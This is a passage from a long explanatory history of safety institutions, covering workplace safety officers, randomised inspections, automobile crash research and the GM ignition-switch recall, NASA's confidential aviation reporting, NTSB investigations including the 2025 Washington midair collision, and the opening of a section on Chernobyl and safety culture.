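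Preventing minor accidents did not always prevent major ones in proportion, although safety managers often took the pyramid to mean that it would. Steel mills had already produced counterexamples. Tube mills cut the number of accidents dramatically, but their severity rate changed much less. When some companies paid foremen a bonus for reducing accidents, minor injuries fell sharply, but severe injuries tended to stay level or rise unless the company also took other measures. Some foremen may also have hidden minor injuries to earn the bonus.

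Blaming workers also suited employers. *Liberalism at Work* describes how industry-backed safety organisations used the idea of "unsafe acts" to argue that government rules could do little good. But DeBlois, an early safety writer who analysed accidents as sequences of events beginning with a hazard, held management responsible.

Heinrich was right that behaviour matters. Chaney found that in repair and fabricating shops, where much of the work was manual, accidents quickly became less frequent whenever a company got the men interested in safety. The mistake was to turn this into a general rule, especially for fatal accidents.

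### Safety officers in German and British law

German law now settles several questions that the American steel companies left open. The Occupational Safety Act of 1973 requires employers to appoint safety specialists with suitable technical training, who report directly to the head of the establishment. The employer cannot tell them how to apply their expertise or penalise them for doing their job. But they only advise, and the employer remains responsible for acting on the advice.

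Germany also has safety delegates, ordinary employees who look out for hazards alongside their normal work, much like the members of U.S. Steel's workmen's committees. The law has required them in firms with more than 20 employees. In 2025 the federal labour ministry proposed raising the threshold to 50 to reduce paperwork, with exceptions for especially dangerous work.

In Britain, regulations made in 1977 allow a trade union that the employer recognises to appoint safety representatives. They may investigate hazards and complaints, inspect the workplace every three months and take paid time off to do so. If two of them ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer must set one up. Representatives can therefore press a complaint without depending on management for their position, but they have no general power to order work to stop.

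### What randomised inspections found

The best causal evidence about workplace safety enforcement comes from government inspections. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries to inspect. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened, and injuries there would often fall anyway after an unusually bad year. Random selection keeps that fall from being mistaken for an effect of the inspection.

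Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces. Levine and colleagues detected no loss of jobs or sales and no effect on whether firms survived. They counted injuries from compensation claims, so the count would also have fallen if inspections had only discouraged workers from claiming. The large fall in costs makes this less likely, because serious injuries are hard to hide. The results come from dangerous industries in one state, and the sample was too small to rule out modest economic harm.

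The study does not show that safety officers are effective, because California inspectors, unlike a company's own safety officers, can fine employers. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on safety officers. Chaney thought management's attitude to safety was very important but could not readily measure its effect, and the early company figures have no control group. The evidence from the blast furnaces suggests that safety staff prevent the most deaths when they can get the company to rebuild something.

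A change in the German threshold could provide a better test, at least for safety delegates. If firms with 21 to 50 employees no longer had to appoint them, researchers could compare injuries at firms that dropped the role with injuries at slightly larger firms that had to keep it.

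## The automobile: crash research, federal standards and recalls

Car makers blamed crashes on careless drivers, much as employers had blamed factory accidents on careless workers. For the first half of the twentieth century, Americans tried to make roads safer mainly by licensing drivers, policing them and urging them to take care. The research that changed this began by examining what had injured the people in a crash, regardless of who had caused it.

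Hugh De Haven, an inventor who never finished his engineering degree, was the first to pursue that question seriously. In 1917 he was the only survivor when two training planes collided in mid-air. According to Ramsey's *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (2015), he spent the rest of his war service collecting the bodies of other casualties and kept seeing injuries that he thought engineers could have prevented. At the time, most people thought surviving a plane crash was luck. De Haven dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, then used newspaper clippings to find eight people who had fallen from great heights. His 1942 paper on falls of 50 to 150 feet argued that the body can survive enormous forces if they are brief and well spread.

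Stopping distance matters most, because for a given speed the average deceleration depends on nothing else:

deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

If a car hits a wall at 30 miles per hour and its front crumples by 60 centimetres, a passenger held firmly to the seat slows down with the car, at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). A loose passenger keeps moving until the dashboard stops him. If the dashboard gives way by five centimetres, he slows down at about 180 g and probably dies, although the driver made the same mistake in both cases.

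John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to test how much deceleration a strapped-in person could withstand. In December 1954 he reached 632 miles per hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds, with a peak of about 46 g. Blood vessels in his eyes burst, but he recovered. His survival made it hard to argue that ordinary car crashes were too violent to survive.

### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon was a public health doctor who became the first head of the federal road safety agency and later ran a research institute funded by car insurers. His paper *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* treats injury much like an infectious disease. Mechanical energy causes injury as the parasite causes malaria, and the car carries that energy as the mosquito carries the parasite. Safety measures can therefore interrupt the process at any point, including long after somebody's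 mistake.

His matrix is a grid for finding those points, with rows for the periods before, during and after the crash and columns for the people, the vehicle and the surroundings. Haddon's own example was a factory machine, but the grid works just as well for a Wisconsin crash described in *Senate Hearing 113-715*. On 24 October 2006 three young women were driving home from a shop in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt when it lost power. The car ran off the road at 71 miles per hour and hit a telephone pole and trees. The airbags did not open. Natasha Weigel and Amy Rademaker died, and Megan Kerns survived with serious injuries.

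| | People | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Practise steering a car whose engine has cut out | Ignition switch too stiff to turn by accident | Wide, level verge on which to recover |
| During | Wear seat belts | Airbags that still work when the engine stops | Breakaway poles; barrier in front of trees |
| After | Teach first aid to other drivers | Fuel tank that does not leak; automatic call for help | Fast ambulance; trauma hospital nearby |

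These are examples of what belongs in each cell, and some may have been in place that night. Keith Young, a state police investigator, worked out that the ignition had slipped from "run" to "accessory", which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The weak switch therefore helped cause the crash and also removed protection during it.

Haddon also distinguished "active" measures, which people must keep taking, from "passive" ones, which work without their help. He preferred passive measures because public health agencies had found them far more effective. Vaccination, for example, did more against polio than closing swimming pools. By the same reasoning, a steering column that collapses on impact should prevent more injuries than a lecture on careful driving.

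### Nader and the 1966 act

In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader brought the case against the car industry to the general public in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Its most famous chapter accused General Motors (GM) of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make it roll over. Another chapter, on the "second collision" in which the occupant hits the inside of the car, was much closer to what the law later addressed. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader's life, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee.

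Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. Nader's argument about the second collision held up much better than the Corvair, which was one of his weaker examples. A federal study published in 1972 found that early Corvairs were no more likely to roll over than comparable cars.

The act told the government to issue minimum standards for how vehicles perform, with objective criteria for passing. The first took effect in 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes them. In its main standard for frontal crashes, a car hits a rigid barrier with instrumented dummies in the front seats. The standard limits the force on the dummy's chest and thighs and also sets a limit for the head. If the head's deceleration is steady, the head score is simple to calculate:

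head injury score = duration in seconds × (deceleration in g)^2.5

The limit for an average-sized man is 700, measured over the worst period of up to 15 thousandths of a second. A steady 74 g for 15 thousandths of a second just reaches the limit, as does about 114 g for five thousandths. The formula puts into law the finding that a body can take more force if it is brief. Car makers may choose which padding, belts or airbags they use to meet the limit.

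### Who checks the car

No American official approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer decides what testing the car needs, attaches a label certifying that it meets the standards, and sells it. NHTSA then buys some new cars from dealers and sends them to laboratories for spot tests. If a model fails, the manufacturer has to recall it.

Recalls also cover dangerous defects that no standard addresses. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and, since a 1974 amendment, repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall. It looks for signs of defects in owners' complaints and in the "early warning" reports of deaths and injuries that a 2000 law requires manufacturers to submit. But the manufacturer knows most about its own parts, and in practice the five days start when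 its staff conclude that a problem is a safety defect, so a company that is slow to decide this also reports late.

European countries check new types of car before they are sold. A manufacturer submits a sample of each new type, an independent technical service tests it or witnesses the tests, and a national authority grants an approval that is valid throughout the European Union. The manufacturer must then show that the cars it builds match the approved sample. If a manufacturer has misunderstood a standard, this process catches the mistake before customers are driving the cars. It is less effective at catching cars that behave differently outside the test, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Since 2020, EU rules have also required checks on cars already on sale.

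Neither system would necessarily have caught the Cobalt's switch. In a barrier test with the key firmly in "run", the airbags would have opened.

### The long fight over airbags

Airbags appealed to Haddon's followers because they protect people who do not buckle up. The federal agency first proposed requiring automatic protection in 1969, but frontal airbags did not become mandatory in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

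Car companies put up most of the resistance. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford went to the White House to complain to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules, and the administration soon postponed the requirement. In 1972 a federal court sided with Chrysler and other carmakers, partly because the agency had not specified its test dummy precisely enough. GM was less consistent, selling about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then dropping the option after weak sales. Haddon complained that for "many unnecessarily bloody years" the companies had successfully shifted attention to the private driver's responsibility.

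The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981. Insurers sued, since they paid for the injuries, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified the cancellation. The following year the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, brought the rule back, but with a provision that the government would drop it if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws. This gave car makers a strong reason to lobby for belt laws, and many states passed them. The government never dropped the rule under this provision, so the country got both the belt laws and the automatic protection.

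Some of the objections to airbags were sound. Early ones had to protect an unbelted man in the federal test, so they inflated with great force, and they killed children and small adults in some minor crashes. Makers later fitted gentler designs after the agency changed the test. (The deadly Takata airbags had a different fault, in a part bought from a supplier.)

### The ignition switch at General Motors

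The Wisconsin crash should have led to a recall within months. Young sent his report to NHTSA, and it later reached GM, but neither acted. GM recalled the car in February 2014, more than seven years after the crash.

The company then hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014) describes a chain of failures that began before the Cobalt existed. A single engineer approved the switch although it was much easier to turn than GM's own specification allowed. Customers soon reported that their engines were cutting out, but GM's engineers considered this a nuisance because a driver could still steer to the side of the road. They did not realise that the airbags stopped working when the engine cut out.

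Because of that mistake, committees debated whether possible fixes were worth the cost, as they might for a defect that didn't affect safety. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015) notes that GM rejected a change to the key that would have greatly reduced the problem for less than a dollar a car. Fortune (2015) puts the eventual recall at about 2.6 million cars, so the better key would have cost under $2.6 million.

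In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged. GM's investigators saw that airbags failed much more often in cars built before the 2008 model year, but their records showed the same switch in all of them, and the engineer told them he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference, which GM's safety staff could have done years earlier.

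Prosecutors traced the deliberate concealment to a later period. They said GM knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags but waited about 20 months to tell NHTSA. Meanwhile, its staff kept the investigation outside the normal recall process, and its dealers went on selling used cars with the faulty switch. GM admitted misleading the regulator and the public, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. The government agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM complied with the agreement.

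GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths. A compensation fund that it paid for but did not control eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). Part of the difference came from which deaths GM chose to count. One Wisconsin family said that the company had left out their daughter because she was in the back seat, which had no airbag that could fail.

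The regulator missed the defect too. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) that NHTSA's investigators had noticed the airbag failures but decided not to open an investigation. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the inspector general's office criticised the investigators for concentrating on problems likely to end in a recall. This saves effort but steers investigators away from puzzling defects like this one. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that GM's early warning reports had listed deaths from 2004 onwards and that Valukas had ignored them.

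GM dismissed 15 employees and appointed a vice president for global vehicle safety. He was responsible for recalls, according to General Motors' *GM Safety Initiatives Listed*, and chief executive Mary Barra told the Senate that he had full access to her (*Testimony of Mary T. Barra*, 2014). The appointment addressed a weakness identified in Valukas's report, which found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker. The company also added 35 safety investigators, for a total of 55, according to Michigan Public's *GM restructuring engineering in response to recall* (2014). A programme called Speak Up for Safety encouraged employees to report hazards. GM's top lawyer would personally review every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial, looking for unresolved engineering problems.

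These changes fit the failures well, but it is hard to tell how much they helped. GM recalled more than 14 million cars in the first half of 2014, possibly because its staff had become quicker to act, because they were clearing a backlog, or because the company was under national scrutiny. A vice president for safety can order a recall only if somebody recognises the hazard. In 2005 the engineers would have had little to tell him, because they did not think they had a safety problem.

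### How many lives the technologies saved

Charles Kahane, a statistician who worked for NHTSA, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Nobody can count people who did not die, so Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, works backwards from those who did. If a technology prevents a fraction e of deaths in some type of crash, then:

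lives saved = deaths that still happened × e ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags. Airbags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Belts cut deaths by 42%, so without belts either, 879 would have died. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so with rigid columns too, 1,000 would have died. Together, the three technologies saved 619 of those 1,000 drivers. Removing them in a different order would change how many of the saved lives are attributed to each technology, but not the total.

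| Technology (Kahane) | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 7% |
| Softer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% |
| Side protection, including side airbags | 32,288 | 5% |
| Everything else | 52,041 | 8% |

Seat belts, an active measure, have saved the most lives by a wide margin, which fits poorly with Haddon's view. But they saved far fewer when drivers could choose whether to wear them. Cars had belts throughout the 1970s, yet all the technologies together saved only about 4,800 lives in 1984. In 1988, after many states had passed belt laws, they saved about 11,300.

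NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer, higher estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The announcement overstates the effect of federal standards by crediting them with all of these. In a companion study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attribute about 63% of the benefits, measured in money, to the requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. The study estimates that the required equipment produced $10.9 trillion in benefits and cost $586 billion, in 2019 dollars.

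Crash ratings gave manufacturers a reason to exceed federal standards, because a car that met them all could still get an embarrassing score. The government began publishing ratings in the late 1970s, and the IIHS, the insurers' institute that Haddon had run, started its own crash tests in 1995.

### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

Kahane's estimate assumes that people would have driven the same way in more dangerous cars. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in his 1975 paper "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation". He argued that drivers want to arrive sooner as well as be safe, so if a device makes driving fast less risky by making crashes less deadly, they will drive faster.

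Suppose a new device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but drivers respond by driving less carefully and have 25% more crashes. Their overall risk of dying is unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so their risk rises by 25%.

Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths before regulation and projected it forward to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new equipment, but he found that actual deaths were close to his projection, so the standards seemed to have saved almost no lives overall. Some of his figures showed fewer deaths among car occupants but more among pedestrians, as the theory predicts.

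This kind of projection depends heavily on what the model includes, and later researchers got different results by changing the model. In 1981 Leon Robertson made a more direct comparison, between cars built before and after the standards that were on the road in the same years. The newer cars had lower occupant death rates and did not kill more pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state belt laws and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. They also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA assumed, which is some reason to think Kahane's total is too high, even if Peltzman's explanation was wrong.

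The best evidence for Peltzman's argument that drivers respond to safety equipment by taking more risks comes from antilock brakes. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet, and researchers compared those taxis with the others. The accident rates were about the same, but the drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively. American results are mixed. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths.

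Drivers probably compensate for some safety devices by driving less carefully, but only slightly for most of the devices that saved the most lives, since they can feel good brakes every day but do not notice a collapsible steering column until they hit it. Peltzman's claim that compensation cancels the whole benefit does not fit the later evidence.

But he was right to ask about pedestrians. Of the 613,501 people Kahane counted as saved, fewer than 3,000 were outside the car. European rules have included pedestrian protection tests since 2005, while NHTSA did not propose a standard for protecting pedestrians' heads until 2024.

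## Aviation: accident investigation and confidential reports of near misses

For years, different people at GM held different pieces of the evidence about the ignition switch. American aviation set up its main system for reporting near misses after a similar failure, in which one airline had a warning that another needed.

On 1 December 1974, high winds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were still 44 miles away, and the captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. He had noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided that it applied only to a route he was not flying. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather in cloud, killing all 92 people aboard.

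The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. Its crew had good weather and could see the mountain, according to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting.

United's pilots had reported their mistake through an anonymous programme that the airline had started that January. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the airline then contacted the Dulles control tower and went over the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. United concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and sent a reminder only to its own crews.

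A wider warning might have saved Flight 514, but TWA and the Air Force had already told the FAA about the underlying problem, that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". Witnesses told the investigators that other pilots and controllers had not reported unsafe conditions because they were afraid of punishment.

### How a report to NASA works

The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975, but it was asking pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which had researchers in human error and no power to punish anyone, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead. The FAA agreed to fund it and to offer limited immunity to pilots who filed reports.

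Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and descends too early, but nobody is hurt. A report then goes through these steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of the event, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics for this work, and one of them may telephone the pilot with questions.
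3. If the report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and removes any other identifying details.
5. Analysts code the most useful reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence. It gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which probably increases reporting more than appeals to public spirit do.

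NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. According to Billings, NASA sent 130 alerts in the system's first quarter and received 108 responses, and 70 of those led to action. Many of the problems are small and easy to fix. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to discover that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait.

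Other reports are useful mainly for research and training. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits them with considerable influence on the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Railways, hospitals and fire services have since copied this reporting system.

### Why the number of reports is not an accident rate

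The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month when it began in 1976 and now usually receives more than 10,000. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is.

The number of reports depends partly on how much people fly and partly on how willing they are to report, as with injury counts under workers' compensation. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Dividing by the number of flights would correct only for the amount of flying. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 10% of them. The next year, over the same number of flights, they have 800 and report 15%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 120 although flying has become safer.

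This makes both increases and decreases in reports ambiguous. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA called a surge in 2023 a sign of a "healthy safety culture". When reports to a separate programme for charter operators declined, its organisers warned that participation might have dropped, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. NASA also warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. They are good evidence of how a mistake can happen, but not of how often it does.

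### The independent investigator

After an accident, investigators need the power to demand evidence, including from the government. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975. This independence matters because the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so investigators will sometimes have to criticise it. For Flight 514, the NTSB gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause but listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusing terminology as a contributing factor.

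The Board is small and relies on outside experts. It invites the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the unions to join an investigation as "parties". They supply engineers and pilots who know the equipment, help gather facts and may propose conclusions. The Board then writes the analysis and decides the cause without them. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part.

This arrangement gives the Board expertise that it could not afford to keep on staff, but a manufacturer that expects to be sued has an interest in what the investigation finds. RAND researchers, whom the Board had asked to review its methods, warned about this conflict of interest in 1999. The Board guards against it mainly by having several parties with opposing interests watch one another and by publishing its evidence as well as its conclusions.

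US federal law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although courts do admit factual reports by the Board's staff. The Board can therefore discuss causes without deciding who has to pay, but its conclusions can still influence a settlement.

The Board's recommendations are not binding. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those it receives, but it may refuse to adopt them. The Board can therefore ask for what it thinks is safest without weighing the cost as a regulator must, but a good recommendation can go unadopted for decades.

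### Just culture and its hard cases

Under just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but they can still be punished for recklessness. This rule is easy to apply to a pilot who misreads a chart or one who flies drunk, but much harder to apply in other cases.

The United and TWA crews made the same mistake, and the only clear difference between them was the weather. Under today's rules, the United pilots could receive immunity but the TWA pilots, had they survived, could not. This is unfair if punishment should depend on conduct. The practical defence of the rule is that investigators will examine a crash anyway, so the government does not need to offer immunity to find out about it.

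People sometimes break a rule deliberately to be safer. In January 2025, an Army helicopter crew near Washington pressed two buttons during flight to change the setting of their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. Army procedures prohibited this because it could distract the crew. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, thinks they probably did it to make the helicopter more visible to other aircraft. NASA's immunity would not cover a deliberate violation like this, even if the motive was sensible.

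Punishing individuals is a poor response when many people break the same rule. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that 49% of helicopters on the route the Army helicopter was flying exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Some of those pilots may not have known they were too high, because their altimeters could read low. Punishing one of them would teach the others to keep quiet and would not fix the altimeters or the route.

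An airline or regulator also cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, although nobody was hurt. Dutch controllers reportedly filed far fewer incident reports afterwards.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, that helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

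The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a charted path called Route 4, which passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter that kept to the 200-foot limit over the river's east bank would have only about 75 feet of vertical space below a landing aeroplane, and less further from the bank. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Safety therefore depended on the helicopter's pilots seeing and avoiding the jet. They twice told the controller they had it in sight, but they may have been looking at another aircraft's lights. The controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, a job the tower could have split between two people. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but its crew did not hear the key words because a crew member had briefly pressed a microphone switch.

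The danger appeared in several sets of records before the collision. Homendy gives these averages for the area around the airport, over periods that differ somewhat:

| Source of data | What it recorded | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | 1.5 |
| FAA radar data for two helicopter routes | Helicopter and aeroplane within 500 feet | 5.6 |
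| The same radar data | Helicopter and aeroplane within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Commands to a pilot to climb or descend | 15 |
| Automated FAA risk detection | Helicopter and aeroplane within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The pilots' reports and the radar data use different definitions, but the gap between 1.5 and 5.6 suggests that many close calls went unreported. Voluntary reports could show that the problem existed but not how large it was.

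Most organisations involved had only some of the relevant information. The airline could not see the FAA's radar data. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme, and its own database contained no near misses in the area. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner, because their own aircraft lacked the alarm system. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned of these alarms.

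The FAA had far more information but used it badly. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. They looked mainly for broken rules, but an encounter can comply with every rule and still be dangerous, especially if the rules allow pilots to keep their distance by eye. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", and it could not show that it had done the required annual reviews of the helicopter routes.

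The pattern is easier to see after a crash. The system that logged 390 encounters a month picked up many flights that were never going to collide, and the FAA could not have closed every airspace with similar numbers. But the FAA's own controllers had already pointed out this danger, so the agency did not have to find it in the data. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group from the tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did neither, and nobody higher up told the group why. The group later asked for collision "hotspots" to be marked on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

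Price also found that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems. More confidentiality might have produced more reports, but it would not have fixed the main failure, which was that the agency received warnings before 2025 and did not move the route, although it could have. In 1974, by contrast, the warning had not reached the airline that needed it.

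The NTSB placed most of the blame on the FAA. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, also lists the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the overloaded tower team and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors.

### What the Board recommended and what the FAA did

In March 2025 the Board urgently recommended banning helicopters from that part of Route 4 whenever aeroplanes were using the runway. Three days later, less than two months after the crash, the FAA removed that part of the route from the charts altogether. Its controllers had first proposed the change more than a decade earlier.

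The Board issued 50 more recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. They included a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of what counts as one, and a process for telling pilots promptly when they have been in one. The most disputed recommendation would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn the crew. The jet's crew got a warning of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. In the Board's simulation, ADS-B In would have given them 59 seconds' warning and indicated where to look.

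In September 2026 the Board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to safety recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The Board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long, so an "unacceptable" rating does not necessarily mean that the FAA refused. By then the FAA had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart.

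The FAA had not committed to requiring ADS-B In. Its head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act alone but would prefer direction from Congress, where the House and the Senate had passed different bills. In one sense the National Transportation Safety Board was doing its job, since it could publicly criticise an agency it did not answer to. But 20 months after the collision, it still could not make the FAA require the equipment.

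### How much safer flying has become

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight.

| Period | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
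| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the last period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Progress since then is less clear. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research and advocacy group, counted 101 airliner accidents in 2025, fewer than in 2024, but more people died (BriefGlance, *Crowded Skies*, 2026). The Washington collision and the Air India crash in Ahmedabad together killed 289 passengers. With roughly five billion boardings that year, these two accidents alone amount to one death per 17 million boardings. Adding the year's smaller crashes brings the risk close to the 2018–22 average.

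Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how much reporting contributed to the long improvement in safety. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented unknowable. Better equipment clearly contributed a great deal. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, radar lets controllers see where aircraft are, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. William Reynard, a director of ASRS, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that human error became more conspicuous as such improvements reduced the other hazards.

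The timing also suggests that equipment contributed more than confidential reporting, at least early on. The worldwide risk halved between the first two periods in the table, when ASRS was new and most countries had nothing like it. Britain started a confidential system only in 1982, and Canada in 1985.

Investigators often helped to decide which equipment airlines had to buy. After the Flight 514 crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warnings. Early versions measured the distance straight down, so they gave little warning of a steep hillside ahead. In the 1990s, Honeywell introduced a version that compared the aircraft's satellite position with a terrain map. Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* reports that Honeywell documented 20 cases in five years in which this version had saved an airliner, and the foundation's president calls these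 systems a key reason for the fall in fatal accidents. Crash investigators share the credit for the lives saved, because their work helped to put the warnings in the cockpit.

Differences between countries suggest that institutions affect safety separately from aircraft design. Airlines around the world fly mostly the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk per boarding in 2018–22 was about 36 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Older aircraft and poorly equipped airports explain some of that gap. Training, maintenance and regulators probably explain much of the rest, and confidential reporting is only one of the things the safer countries do differently.

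## Chernobyl and the study of safety culture

Two airlines can fly the same aircraft under the same rules and still differ in how seriously their staff take warnings. Specialists attribute such differences to safety culture, a term that spread after the Chernobyl accident.

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing a backup source of electricity when reactor 4 went out of control and exploded. That August, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this account plausible. In its report that year, the group mainly blamed the operators and criticised the plant's lack of "safety culture".

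### What the 1992 revision changed

The Soviet scientists had left out the important fact that an emergency shutdown could at first raise the power at the bottom of the reactor. Operators shut the reactor down by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. A length of graphite hung below each rod, with water beneath it. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there could speed up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

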